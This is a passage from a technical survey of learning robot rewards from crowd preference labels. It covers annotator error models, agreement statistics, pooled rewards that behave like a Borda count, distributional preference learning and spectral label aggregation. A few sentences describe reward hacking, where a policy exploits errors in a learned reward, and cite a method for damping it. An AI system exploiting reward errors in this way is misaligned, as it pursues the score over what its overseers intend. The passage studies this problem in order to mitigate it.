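|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | Errs more often when the reward gap is small | β = 1 |
| Myopic | Gives later steps more weight | γ = 0.9 |
| Mistake | Flips its answer regardless of the gap | ε = 0.1 |
| Skip | Gives no label when both segments are poor | Minimum total above 0 |
| Equal | Calls a tie when the totals are close | Tie threshold above 0 |

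Each test changed one setting and left the others at the values of a perfect annotator.

An annotator's error rate depends on the scale of the rewards as well as on β. With β = 1, Ana errs 20% of the time on the cup comparison, but she would almost never err if all rewards were ten times larger. The 10% in the mistake setting produces more errors than the 10% of random answers that Christiano and colleagues assumed, because half of all random answers are right by chance.

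With γ = 0.9 and a segment of 50 steps, the last ten steps carry 65% of the weight and the first half carries 7%. If the arm passes the laptop in the first half, a myopic Ben hardly counts it, and his labels will look like Ana's. He would also give the same answers if asked again, because his error isn't random. Ties and skips that follow a fixed threshold would repeat too. Asking a question twice therefore exposes only the stochastic and mistake types.

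Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an older method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods often did badly when labels were stochastic or mistaken. Skipped questions and ties did much less harm, and on the four-legged robot they led to better policies than perfect answers to every question. This may be because forcing a choice between two nearly equal segments pushes their learned total rewards apart.

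All five error types in B-Pref start from one true reward, so a method can do well on all of B-Pref without being tested on annotators whose preferences differ. Chhan and colleagues drew β, γ and ε at random for each annotator, so their annotators made different errors but shared the same preferences.

### How scripted labels differ from human ones

In the first batch of the walker study, the crowd and the scripted annotator judged the same segments, so their labels can be compared directly. Metcalf and colleagues trained policies on each set of labels, then continued for nine more batches. A score of 1 in the table means the policy did as well as one trained on the true reward.

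| | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd majority matches script, first batch | 71% | 75% | 58% |
| Score after first batch, crowd labels | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Score after first batch, scripted labels | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Score after last batch, crowd labels | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Score after last batch, scripted labels | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

After one batch, the crowd's labels trained better policies than the script's on all three tasks. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to the crowd's ties, which train the reward model to score two kinds of flailing as equally useless, whereas the script always ranks one higher. The crowd and the script agreed least on running, yet the two policies scored almost the same there, so low agreement does not by itself predict a bad policy.

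The crowd and scripted labels then led to similar policies until the last batch, after which the crowd-trained policies fell behind. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to rank behaviour that is already close to the goal. The policy trained on crowd labels to walk actually ran, with both feet off the ground at one point. But by the time the gap appeared, each policy had produced its own segments, so the gap reflects both the quality of the labels and the effect of earlier labels on the data. The scores also come from the script's reward, which gives the scripted labels an advantage.

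Scripted labels can also change which method looks best. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) compared three methods using scripted and human labels. Two did about as well with scripted labels as with human ones, but the third did much worse. The paper concludes that researchers should not treat the two kinds of label as interchangeable.

Scripted annotators are still useful for finding faults in a method quickly, because the true reward is known. But good results with them are only weak evidence that a method will work with a real crowd.

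### Agreement corrected for chance

Two people who press random keys on two-option questions agree half the time, so a raw agreement of 55% is close to nothing. Statisticians correct for this with a family of measures called kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching labels and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often people use each answer. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. If people choose the two options equally often, 55% agreement gives a kappa of 0.10 and 68% gives 0.36. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two people, and Fleiss' kappa measures it among larger groups.

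In the walker study, agreement between annotators rose from a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.1 in the first batch to 0.45 in the last, probably because later pairs more often contained one clearly better segment. But agreement was highest just before the crowd-trained policies fell behind, so people can agree on labels that do not teach the robot what it still needs to learn.

Metcalf and colleagues also tested whether filtering pairs by annotator agreement helps. After the first batch, they compared training on the 100 pairs with the most agreement, the 100 with the least, and 100 random pairs. The high-agreement pairs gave worse policies than random ones for standing (0.55 against 0.66) and walking (0.56 against 0.87), and slightly better ones for running. The low-agreement pairs gave the worst policies on every task. Keeping only high-agreement pairs removes errors, but also close comparisons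 that the reward model may need.

Kappa can be low even when people want the same things, because labeling errors also lower it. Two people with identical preferences and a 20% error rate reach only 0.36. To know how much of the disagreement is error, a researcher has to know how often people change their answer when they label the same pair again, but the platform in the walker study did not let anyone label a pair twice.

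*A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (2021) reports how well four people agreed with themselves and with each other when scoring scenes of a robot moving among humans on two questions. Each person scored 200 scenes twice, and each pair of people had at least 609 scenes in common. On the first question, their agreement with themselves was "almost perfect" on the usual scale for kappa (above 0.8). Their agreement with each other was mostly "substantial" (between 0.6 and 0.8).

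That gap suggests that the four people did differ, though it could also arise if one person scored more strictly. People agreed less with each other on the second question, which involved moving efficiently towards a goal. The paper suggests that they have different ideas about how a robot should do this, which may be right. But they were also less consistent in their own answers to this question, so part of the drop is error.

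### Asking some questions twice and some of several people

Repeated questions give an estimate of error, and shared questions then show how much disagreement is left over. Suppose each person errs independently on 20% of two-option comparisons. Someone who answers the same comparison twice gives matching labels if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68.$$

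Two people who share the same preferences also match 68% of the time, for the same reason. When two people truly prefer different segments, their labels match only if exactly one of them errs, which happens 32% of the time. If they truly differ on a share $d$ of comparisons, their overall agreement is

$$0.68(1-d) + 0.32d = 0.68 - 0.36d.$$

If two people agree on 55% of shared comparisons, then $0.68 - 0.36d = 0.55$, and they truly differ on about 36% of them. Without the repeats, a designer might have treated the whole 45% disagreement as real difference, or as noise.

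For any self-agreement $s$ and agreement between people $a$, the estimate is

$$d = \frac{s-a}{2s-1}.$$

This version assumes that both people are equally consistent. If they are not, the designer can divide the kappa between the two people by the square root of the product of each person's kappa with themselves. The result is $1-2d$, provided that chance agreement is 50%. In the example, 0.10 divided by 0.36 is 0.28, so $d$ is again 36%.

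This calculation can show whether Ana and Ben disagree because of error or because they prefer different segments, which a single conflict between them could not. If both answered the cup comparison many times, Ana would match her own answers 68% of the time, Ben would match his 77% of the time, and they would match each other only 28% of the time. The calculation then estimates a true difference of 100%, which is right because they prefer different segments. For two people with Ana's weights, the estimate would be zero, because they would match each other as often as they matched themselves.

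The method needs a lot of data. With 100 shared comparisons and 100 repeats from each person, the 36% could plausibly be anything from 9% to 64%. With 1,000 shared comparisons, the range narrows to about 26% to 46%. The design from the previous section, in which ten people each answer 20 shared questions and ten repeats, can give a rough average for the group but is little use for judging any one person. Ana could easily match her own earlier answers on anywhere from four to nine of her ten repeats.

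Annotators who remember their earlier answers look more consistent than they are. If they remember 30% of the repeated questions and copy their old answers, self-agreement rises from 68% to about 78%, and two people who want exactly the same thing seem to differ on 17% of comparisons. To reduce this effect, a designer can wait longer before repeating a question, leave repeats unmarked and swap the options' positions on the screen. In *RoboInF* (2026), a benchmark for how faithfully robots follow instructions, an annotator repeated 16 items after at least 24 hours without seeing the original marks. Those marks were factual, such as when a gripper touched an object, but the same delay would work for preferences. If the wait is too long, though, people may change their minds, and the calculation will count that as error.

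Variation in difficulty is a more serious problem. Suppose half of the comparisons are easy, with 5% error, and half are hard, with 35%. The average error is still 20%, but self-agreement is now 72.5%. If two people differ on every hard comparison and no easy one, the true difference is 50%, but the formula gives 10%. If they differ on every easy comparison and no hard one, it gives 90%. A designer should therefore choose the repeated questions from those that several people answer, and do the calculation separately for close and clear comparisons. If the repeats come from an easier set, even people with identical preferences will seem to differ.

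Some errors are stable, so repeating a question will not reveal them. Someone who has misread the instructions may give the same wrong answer twice and disagree with everyone else, as a person with different preferences would. An expert filter like the one Yuan and colleagues used cannot separate these cases, and neither can a method that estimates reliability while fitting the reward, unless it makes further assumptions. Asking people why they chose works better. *FARPLS* (2024), a study of how people label robot trajectories, had participants compare 36 pairs of pick-and-place motions and then interviewed them about their criteria and difficulties. Ben's label was a preference if he explains that he was worried about the laptop, but an error if he thought the question asked which arm was slower.

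### Repeated questions in RobotEQ 3.0

*RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset designed around this distinction. Ten people chose what a robot should do in the same 1,800 pictured scenes, such as one with a wheelchair user at a crowded tourist attraction, giving 18,000 responses in total. Each scene came with five reasonable actions, and people could select several if they liked them equally. They chose 2.24 actions per scene on average.

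Zhang and colleagues treat differences between participants as preferences and do not take a majority vote. To estimate error separately, they showed everyone the same 20 scenes a second time without marking them as repeats. Each participant made 100 decisions about whether to select an action, and their consistency is the share of those decisions that stayed the same the second time. The researchers give more consistent participants more weight when they average a model's accuracy over the ten people. The weights don't change anyone's labels, and a consistent participant doesn't lose weight for disagreeing with the others.

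The consistency measure does not correct for chance. Someone who selected actions at random at the average rate would repeat about half of their decisions and so get about half the weight of a perfectly consistent person. With kappa, which corrects for chance, their weight would be close to zero.

The ten participants also provide little evidence of how much people differ in general, because Zhang and colleagues chose them from 20 volunteers for having the most divergent questionnaire answers, and they come mainly from a Chinese cultural background. The labelling screen asked for the "most appropriate" actions, so some participants may have chosen what would suit anyone rather than what they would like themselves.

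Some evidence suggests that the differences are real. The researchers gave 18 AI models parts of each participant's questionnaire, which covered personality, trust in robots and similar traits. The models' scores for predicting that person's choices rose by 2 to 17 points. But these figures use the best of ten versions of the questionnaire data for each person and model, which inflates the gain. Giving the models a different participant's questionnaire answers would be a useful check, since a similar gain would mean the personal details were not responsible.

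The dataset could also support the calculation above. Zhang and colleagues measure how much two people's choices overlap but do not correct it for error. The 20 repeated scenes show how much each person's choices overlap with their own earlier ones. Comparing these two overlaps on the repeated scenes would give a first estimate of how much of the disagreement comes from different preferences rather than error, although 20 scenes are too few to draw firm conclusions about any particular pair of people.

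## What one reward learns from conflicting labels

A pooled reward is fitted to everyone's labels as if one person had given them. When people want different things, the fit still produces definite numbers, which we can derive with a little algebra.

### The cup comparison with Ana and Ben pooled

Suppose a large crowd labels segments A and B, and a share $q$ of the labels choose A. Write $g$ for the gap $R(A)-R(B)$ in the pooled reward. The average cross-entropy loss per label is

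$$-q\log\sigma(g) - (1-q)\log\big(1-\sigma(g)\big).$$

The slope of this loss is $\sigma(g)-q$, so the loss is lowest where the predicted chance of choosing A equals the observed share. Solving for the gap gives

$$g = \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

The fitted gap is therefore the log-odds of the share of labels that choose A. If everyone has Ana's weights, 80% of the labels choose A and the gap comes out at 1.4, which is her true gap. Her errors do no harm, because the Bradley–Terry model expects them. With people like Ben in the crowd, the same formula gives these results:

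| Share of people with Ana's weights | Labels choosing A | Fitted gap | Mean of the true gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80.2% | +1.40 | +1.40 |
| 60% | 53.3% | +0.13 | +0.08 |
| 56% | 50.6% | +0.03 | −0.05 |
| 50% | 46.6% | −0.14 | −0.25 |
| 0% | 13.0% | −1.90 | −1.90 |

With equal numbers of each type, the pooled reward scores B only slightly above A, although everyone in the crowd has a clear preference. A crowd in which everyone barely preferred B would produce the same reward. The ranking depends on who is recruited, since raising the share of Ana types from 50% to 60% is enough to put A ahead. It also depends on chance, since with only 100 labels from the evenly split crowd, A would come out ahead roughly one time in four.

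The pooled reward ranks A higher, at 56%, even though B has the higher mean reward. Ben feels more strongly about this comparison than Ana does, with a reward gap of 1.9 against her 1.4. But the logistic curve flattens as gaps grow, so his larger gap changes his labels less than it changes the mean.

### Many segments and the Borda count

A real reward model has to fit many comparisons at once. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when the labels depend on something that the model doesn't receive as input, such as who answered. They proved that the pooled reward ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule named after the 18th-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. With $n$ segments, the Borda count of A is

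$$\text{Borda}(A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{C} P(A \succ C),$$

where $P(A \succ C)$ is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers A to C, and A's comparison with itself counts as one half. In other words, it is A's average win rate against the field.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Setting the slope of the loss to zero for each segment's score yields

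$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{C}\sigma\big(R(A)-R(C)\big) = \text{Borda}(A).$$

The left side is the win rate that the model predicts for A. Every segment is compared with the same set of segments, so a higher score means a higher predicted win rate, and the scores must rank the segments in the same order as the Borda counts. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it.

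The proof assumes unlimited labels, comparisons drawn evenly from all pairs, and a model that can give each segment any score. A neural network trained on 2,000 labels meets none of these conditions exactly, so its ranking will only approximate the Borda count.

A high average win rate is different from a high average reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues built a three-option example, adapted here to robot motions, in which nobody makes errors.

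| | Reward for 60% of people | Reward for 30% | Reward for 10% | Mean reward | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| Motion 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| Motion 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

Motion 1 has by far the highest mean, and 60% of people prefer it to either alternative. Yet the pooled reward puts motion 2 about 0.15 ahead, because motion 2 beats motion 3 for 90% of people. The fitted model predicts that 46% of people will choose motion 1 over motion 2, but 60% do. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of Borda-like rules, which can pass over an option that beats every other one head-to-head.

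The Borda count can also be read as the average, over people, of the share of options each person would rank below A. A person who loves motion 1 can only put it at the top of their list, so the difference between 10 and 3 disappears. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that a pooled reward can neglect a minority with a lot at stake, but that a rule that follows the mean can be dominated by whoever has the most extreme preferences.

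They also point out that the Borda count gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If Ana understood the rule, she could help segment A by labelling every slow, careful motion as worse than a spill. Paid annotators have little to gain from this, but people who share a household robot might benefit.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling does rank options by mean reward when deviations from the mean are independent from one option to the next and follow the same distribution for all options. Ordinary carelessness roughly meets these conditions, but Ben's deviations do not, because he marks down every segment that passes near the laptop.

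### The choice of segments can change the ranking

If everyone shares one reward and follows the Bradley–Terry model, the choice of segments affects how precisely a designer learns the ranking but not the ranking itself. When people differ, the choice can also change the ranking, because the Borda count depends on which segments are being compared.

Segment D carries the cup straight over the laptop, with 0.8 on speed and 0 on clearance. Ana prefers A to D and D to B, while Ben ranks D below both A and B. With equal numbers of people like Ana and Ben and a pool of A, B and D, B has the highest Borda count, at 0.553 against 0.548 for A. Adding a near-copy of D raises A's count to 0.581 and B's to only 0.572, so A takes the lead although nobody's preferences have changed. A gains more because D falls between A and B in Ana's ranking but not in Ben's, so comparisons with D register her preference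 for A more strongly than his preference for B.

Near-copies are common in robot data because a policy repeats the same behavior and a program cuts many similar segments from its runs. Halpern and colleagues describe the same problem with paraphrased answers from language models. They add that near-duplicates are hard to deal with, unlike exact duplicates, which are easy to merge.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, examined how often this could matter with real opinions. For 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys, they estimated how much different groups of respondents valued each answer and calculated Borda rankings. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could alter the ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. For half of those 306, shifting less than a quarter of the comparisons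 to different answers was enough to change the ranking. The comparisons were calculated rather than collected, and survey answers are very different from robot motions, but the result suggests that the problem isn't confined to invented examples.

### Learning a spread for each option

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a remedy called distributional preference learning. The model gives each option a distribution of possible rewards instead of a single score. In the simpler version, this is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and the chance that a random annotator prefers A to B is

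$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training chooses the means and spreads that make the labels most probable. Another version spreads probability over ten fixed reward values, which allows for a crowd with two separate camps.

In a synthetic test, the options were numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone's reward equalled the number. Above 0.8, the reward was twice the number for half of the people and zero for the other half. The mean reward keeps rising up to 1, but an ordinary reward model trained on the pooled comparisons followed the Borda count, which is highest just below 0.8. Options there win 90% of their comparisons, while those above 0.8 win only about half. The distributional model correctly gave a wide spread of rewards to options above 0.8 and a narrow spread to the others.

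The method also yields a summary for a whole dataset. It is the share of all variation in reward that comes from differences between options, as opposed to spread within them:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)+\mathrm{E}(s^2)}.$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on chatbot answers, with some labels favouring the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the mixture, so the conflict was detectable even though the model was not given the instruction behind each label. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, the ordinary pooled reward scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Judging each answer by the bottom 1% of its reward distribution cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The conflict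 was between two sets of instructions, and a language model supplied half of the labels, so the test is limited evidence of how well the method detects differences between people.

An engineer could use a wide spread to choose which segments to look at before deployment, such as those that pass close to the laptop. But on the cup comparison alone, a 46.6% share for A determines only the ratio inside $\Phi$, which is −0.085, so a small gap with a narrow spread fits as well as a large gap with a wide one. The model can distinguish these two cases only from comparisons of A and B with many other segments.

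Even unlimited comparisons may not reveal the mean reward. Suppose A is worth 0 to everyone. In one crowd, half the people value B at 3 and half at −1. In another, half value B at 1 and half at −3. If nobody makes errors, both crowds split evenly between A and B, yet B's mean reward is 1 in the first and −1 in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this example to prove that no method can always rank options correctly by mean reward from such labels. Shirali and colleagues extend the proof to people who make errors, as long as the labels are anonymous.

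A wide spread also doesn't show whether people disagree or make mistakes. Siththaranjan and colleagues count both as hidden influences on the label. A segment that is hard to see can produce the same spread as one that divides opinion. Separating the two requires some information about who answered, and Shirali and colleagues show that pairs of labels from the same person are enough for an estimate. Suppose a person drawn from an equal mix of Anas and Bens answers the cup comparison twice. The probability of choosing A both times is 33%, compared with 22% if everyone were the same and chose A 46.6% of the time. Their formula uses this difference to estimate how much the reward gap varies across people, giving a variance of about 1.9. The true variance is 2.7, and the estimate is too low because the formula approximates the logistic curve with a straight line.

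Robots raise a further difficulty that chatbots mostly avoid, because a robot's rewards add up over many steps while a chatbot's answer gets one score. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, point out that a separate spread of rewards for each state doesn't record which person got which reward from step to step. Suppose that at each of two steps, half of the people get a reward of 1 and the other half get 0. If the same people get 0 both times, they total 0 and the others total 2. If people take turns, everyone totals 1. The spreads at each step are identical in both cases, so the model can't distinguish a motion that always ignores Ben from one that treats him and Ana equally.

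### From a flattened reward to behaviour

Pooling shrinks reward gaps mainly where people disagree, which can change the best policy. Shrinking every gap by the same factor would not, because only relative rewards matter. Ana and Ben both want the cup to stay upright, so the pooled reward keeps a large penalty for tipping it. Their strong views about the laptop nearly cancel, so small errors in the reward model can decide how close the arm passes to it. An error of 0.3 could easily reverse the pooled gap of 0.14 between A and B, but it would not change their order in a reward fitted to Ana alone.

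Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it searches for the behaviour that scores highest, even if the score is high only because the reward is wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* notes that agents usually treat a reward model's predictions as the truth once its training ends. The 2026 paper instead lowers the reward where annotations vary, to keep the policy from exploiting ambiguous regions. It uses hand-made annotations in place of a learned reward, so the method still needs testing on real crowd labels.

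Optimisation can also turn a slight lead into a near-certain choice. Halpern and colleagues explain this for language models, where training usually penalises a policy for drifting from its starting point. The policy that best balances reward against this penalty has odds of choosing A over B equal to the starting odds multiplied by $e^{\beta g}$, where $g$ is A's reward minus B's and $\beta$ sets how much weight training gives to reward relative to the penalty. If the arm starts out equally likely to take either path, $\beta$ is 20 and $g$ is the pooled gap of −0.14, the trained arm chooses B 94% of the time, although only 53% of the labels favoured B. Without the penalty, the best policy would always choose B.

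A single reward learned from everyone's labels can favor a compromise that few people wanted. In an example about text summaries by Shirali and colleagues, a third of users give long summaries a reward of 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. Another third swap the values for long and short. The rest give medium summaries 1 and the others 0. Long and short summaries each have a mean reward of 1.33 and medium ones have 1.0, but the pooled reward ranks medium first. A robot that hands people a mug could face a similar disagreement. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues note that a person's dominant hand may affect which side they want to receive an object on, and a mug held out in the middle may suit neither left-handed nor right-handed people.

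However, medium summaries lead by only 0.013 in the fitted reward. Distinguishing that lead from chance would take about 100,000 labels on one of these comparisons, so with a realistic dataset any of the three lengths could get the highest reward. Compromises can also be good. If the arm can gain a lot of clearance by slowing down slightly, a middle path may nearly satisfy both Ana and Ben. A compromise is bad when most people find it much worse than the option they prefer.

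### Keeping one reward but making it steadier

In *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, Xue, An and colleagues (2023) keep a single reward and try to stop conflicting labels from making it fluctuate during training. They add two parts to PEBBLE, the online method by Lee and colleagues.

The reward model first turns each state and action into a bell-shaped distribution over a short list of hidden numbers, called a latent space. It then draws a sample from that distribution and converts it into a reward. The training loss is

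$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}} + \phi \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\mid s,a)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big).$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss. The KL divergence measures how far the distribution for a given state and action lies from the prior, a fixed standard bell curve. This penalty grows as the distribution moves away from the prior, so training moves it only when this improves the fit to the labels enough. That limits how much the model can memorise about individual inputs, including their wrong labels. Designers usually keep such a penalty small, but Xue and colleagues set $\phi$ to 100.

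The other part combines an ensemble of several reward models. For each state and action, a model gets more weight the further its distribution is from the prior, because a model that has learned nothing about an input tends to return the prior. If three models have divergences from the prior of 2, 1 and 1, their weights are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. The weight depends on how much a model has learned about an input, whether or not it is correct, so a model that has closely fitted wrong labels can also be far from the prior and get a large weight.

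Xue and colleagues tested the method on three simulated walking and running tasks and three robot-arm tasks, with 100 scripted annotators for each task. The annotators made the kinds of error defined in B-Pref, except skipping. The researchers drew each annotator's settings at random, with up to a 20% chance of flipping an answer. The results are averages over five runs.

| Task | PEBBLE with the mixed annotators | With the added method |
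|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | About half the score reached with a perfect annotator | Almost the same as with a perfect annotator |
| Running cheetah | Far below the perfect-annotator score | Close to it |
| Four-legged walker | No workable policy | Near-optimal |
| Button press and hammer | Well below the perfect-annotator success rate | Close to it |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | Below the perfect-annotator success rate | Improved, with a gap remaining |

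The penalty seems to account for much of the gain. On the cheetah task, the score rose from around 200 to 400 and then to nearly 600 as $\phi$ went from 1 to 10 to 100. The predicted rewards also covered a narrower range, from −0.5 to 0 instead of −0.6 to 0.15, and only really good actions received high values. On the two-legged walker, the only task used for the ensemble comparisons, a single reward model lowered the score and a plain average of several models made training fluctuate.

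On the cheetah task, Xue and colleagues' method clearly outperformed PEBBLE with ten annotators, and by a larger margin with 100. With a single imperfect annotator, both methods fell short of the perfect-annotator score. Xue and colleagues conclude that their method suits diverse preferences. But, as in B-Pref, all the annotators share one true reward and differ only in the errors they make, so the experiment doesn't test the method on people who want different things from the robot.

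That makes it good evidence for using the method when a crowd broadly agrees but labels badly, because a correct shared ranking exists and the labels on most clear comparisons agree with it. With equal numbers of people like Ana and Ben, every model in the ensemble would fit the same labels, and the single gap that best fits those labels on the cup comparison is −0.14. Giving more weight to the confident models can't recover the separate gaps of 1.4 for Ana and −1.9 for Ben. Xue and colleagues describe their work as separate from methods that try to capture different intentions in a crowd.

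Researchers could test what happens with such a crowd by using scripted users with different weights as well as errors, like those Kim and colleagues created. A steadier reward could even make the problem harder to notice, because fluctuations in training give a designer a reason to check the labels.

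## Combining several people's labels on the same comparison

Fitting a pooled reward uses each label separately. When several people label the same comparison, a designer can instead merge their labels into one and fit the reward model to the merged labels. Merging can help when some annotators are much more careful than others. It assumes that the annotators share a reward, so that every comparison has a right answer, which is the segment with the higher total reward.

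### Majority votes and weighted votes

The simplest way to merge labels is a majority vote. Suppose an expert picks the right segment 90% of the time, two novices do so 60% of the time, and all three err independently. The majority is right when at least two of them are, which happens with probability

$$0.9\cdot0.6\cdot0.6 + 2\cdot0.9\cdot0.6\cdot0.4 + 0.1\cdot0.6\cdot0.6 = 0.792.$$

That is worse than the expert alone, because the novices can outvote her.

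A better rule gives accurate people more weight. Write $f_i = +1$ if person $i$ chose A and $-1$ if they chose B, and let $p_i$ be their accuracy. If A and B are equally likely to be right beforehand, each vote for A multiplies the odds in A's favour by $p_i/(1-p_i)$, and each vote for B divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the most probable answer is

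$$\mathrm{sign}\left(\sum_i f_i \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right).$$

The voting weights are 2.20 for the expert and 0.41 for each novice. The two novices have a combined weight of only 0.81, so the merged label always matches the expert's and is right 90% of the time. Outvoting her would require six novices who all disagree with her.

Any vote also discards the margin. If many panels of five people with Ana's reward weights vote on the cup comparison, 94% of the panels choose A, and a reward model fitted to their votes puts the gap at 2.8 instead of 1.4. This does little harm when everyone shares a reward, because voting multiplies most gaps by a similar factor. But if each panel has eleven people drawn from a population split equally between Ana's weights and Ben's, 41% of the panels choose A and the fitted gap is −0.37, which overstates B's lead compared with the pooled reward's gap of −0.14.

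### Learning who is accurate without the right answers

The designer usually doesn't know how accurate each annotator is. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces one solution to a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene. A program estimates the right answers, often by majority vote, and scores each annotator against that estimate. It then estimates the answers again, giving more weight to the higher-scoring annotators, and repeats until the answers stop changing. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, point out that this method can settle on a poor solution if the first estimate is bad. Their alternative, the spectral meta-learner, calculates voting weights directly from how people's labels vary together.

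It works because people who err independently have only the right answer in common. If two of them agree more often than chance, both must tend to find it (or both must tend to avoid it). Someone who presses random keys agrees with nobody more often than chance. Parisi and colleagues prove that the covariance between two people's labels is

$$q_{ij} = (1-b^2)(2p_i-1)(2p_j-1),$$

where $b$ is the share of comparisons on which A is right minus the share on which B is right. Here $p_i$ is balanced accuracy, the average of a person's accuracy when A is right and when B is right. If A were always the better segment, every covariance would be zero and agreement would reveal nothing. Shuffling which segment counts as A keeps $b$ near zero, and the covariance is then twice the agreement rate minus one.

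| Pair | Agreement | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and first novice | 58% | 0.16 |
| Expert and second novice | 58% | 0.16 |
| The two novices | 52% | 0.04 |

The covariances alone are enough to recover the expert's accuracy:

$$2p-1 = \sqrt{\frac{0.16\times0.16}{0.04}} = 0.8, \qquad p = 0.9.$$

Covariances estimated from real labels are noisy. With 100 shared comparisons, chance typically shifts each one by about 0.1, which is more than the entire covariance between the novices. A larger crowd helps because each person can be checked against many others. The program assigns each annotator a number so that the product of any two annotators' numbers matches their covariance as closely as possible. These numbers come from the leading eigenvector of a suitably corrected covariance matrix and are used as the voting weights. In a simulation by Parisi and colleagues with 100 voters and 600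 questions, the most accurate voter had the largest weight at least 80% of the time.

Parisi and colleagues correct the matrix's diagonal, which holds each person's covariance with themselves. For balanced labels, these entries are 1 however accurate the person is, so the correction replaces them with values estimated from the other entries. Without the correction, the weights in the example would be in the ratio 1 : 0.77 : 0.77, so the novices could outvote the expert again and accuracy would fall back to 79.2%. The uncorrected diagonal distorts the weights less as the number of people grows.

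Even with the correction, the weights are proportional to $2p-1$, which only approximates the log-odds. The approximation is good for accuracies near 50% but gives very accurate people too little weight. Five unanimous novices would overrule the expert by 1.0 to 0.8, although log-odds weights would give her the larger total, 2.20 to 2.03. Reversing the sign of every weight fits the covariances equally well, so the program chooses the sign by assuming that most annotators do better than chance.

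### When annotators make the same mistakes

The calculation above can be badly wrong when annotators don't label independently. If the novices sit together and always give the same answer, their covariance rises to 1, and the calculation puts their accuracy at 100% and the expert's at 58%. Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, found strong dependence between groups of programs that detect mutations in DNA. People who label robot behavior could show the same pattern without ever meeting, for example if some of them received the same misleading instructions.

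Jaffe and colleagues check sets of four annotators. If the four err independently, $q_{12}q_{34}$ equals $q_{14}q_{32}$, apart from sampling noise. Repeated mismatches between the two products for the same people suggest that they share a source of error, and the program can group them before weighting their votes. But people who share a preference can produce the same mismatches.

Differences in difficulty between comparisons also violate the assumption. In the earlier example with 5% error on easy comparisons and 35% on hard ones, the method would estimate everyone's accuracy at 84% instead of 80%. This matters less than copying does, because it raises everyone's estimate by a similar amount and hardly changes the voting weights.

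### Crowd-PrefRL

Chhan and colleagues applied the spectral meta-learner to robot preferences in Crowd-PrefRL. They simulated 100 crowds of each of three sizes (7, 11 and 15 annotators), who labelled segments from a two-legged walker. In about 90% of the crowds, the spectral labels had a lower error rate than the majority vote, usually by 0 to 4 percentage points. They also nearly always had fewer errors than the best single annotator. The gain over the majority vote was larger when the annotators' error rates varied more, as expected, since weighting the votes doesn't help when everyone is equally accurate.

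These annotators shared one reward and erred more often on close comparisons, so their errors weren't fully independent, but the method still did well. Chhan and colleagues describe the weights as the leading eigenvector of the ordinary covariance matrix. If they didn't correct the diagonal, the results from smaller crowds may understate how well the method can perform.

To test whether a few percentage points of label error affect the trained policies, the researchers used labels from two crowds of 15. The spectral labels had about 4 percentage points less error than the majority vote for the first crowd, and about the same error for the second. With the first crowd, the spectral labels produced better policies on all three locomotion tasks, and the two-legged and four-legged walkers came close to policies trained on perfect labels. With the second crowd, the differences were small. The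 averages cover six runs per method, because the researchers ran ten and dropped the best two and worst two.

Chhan and colleagues believe that a small gain in label accuracy compounds during online training, because a better early reward leads to more useful segments for the next round of labels. This is plausible, but they did not isolate the effect. Training both methods on the same fixed segments would show how much of the gain remains without this compounding.

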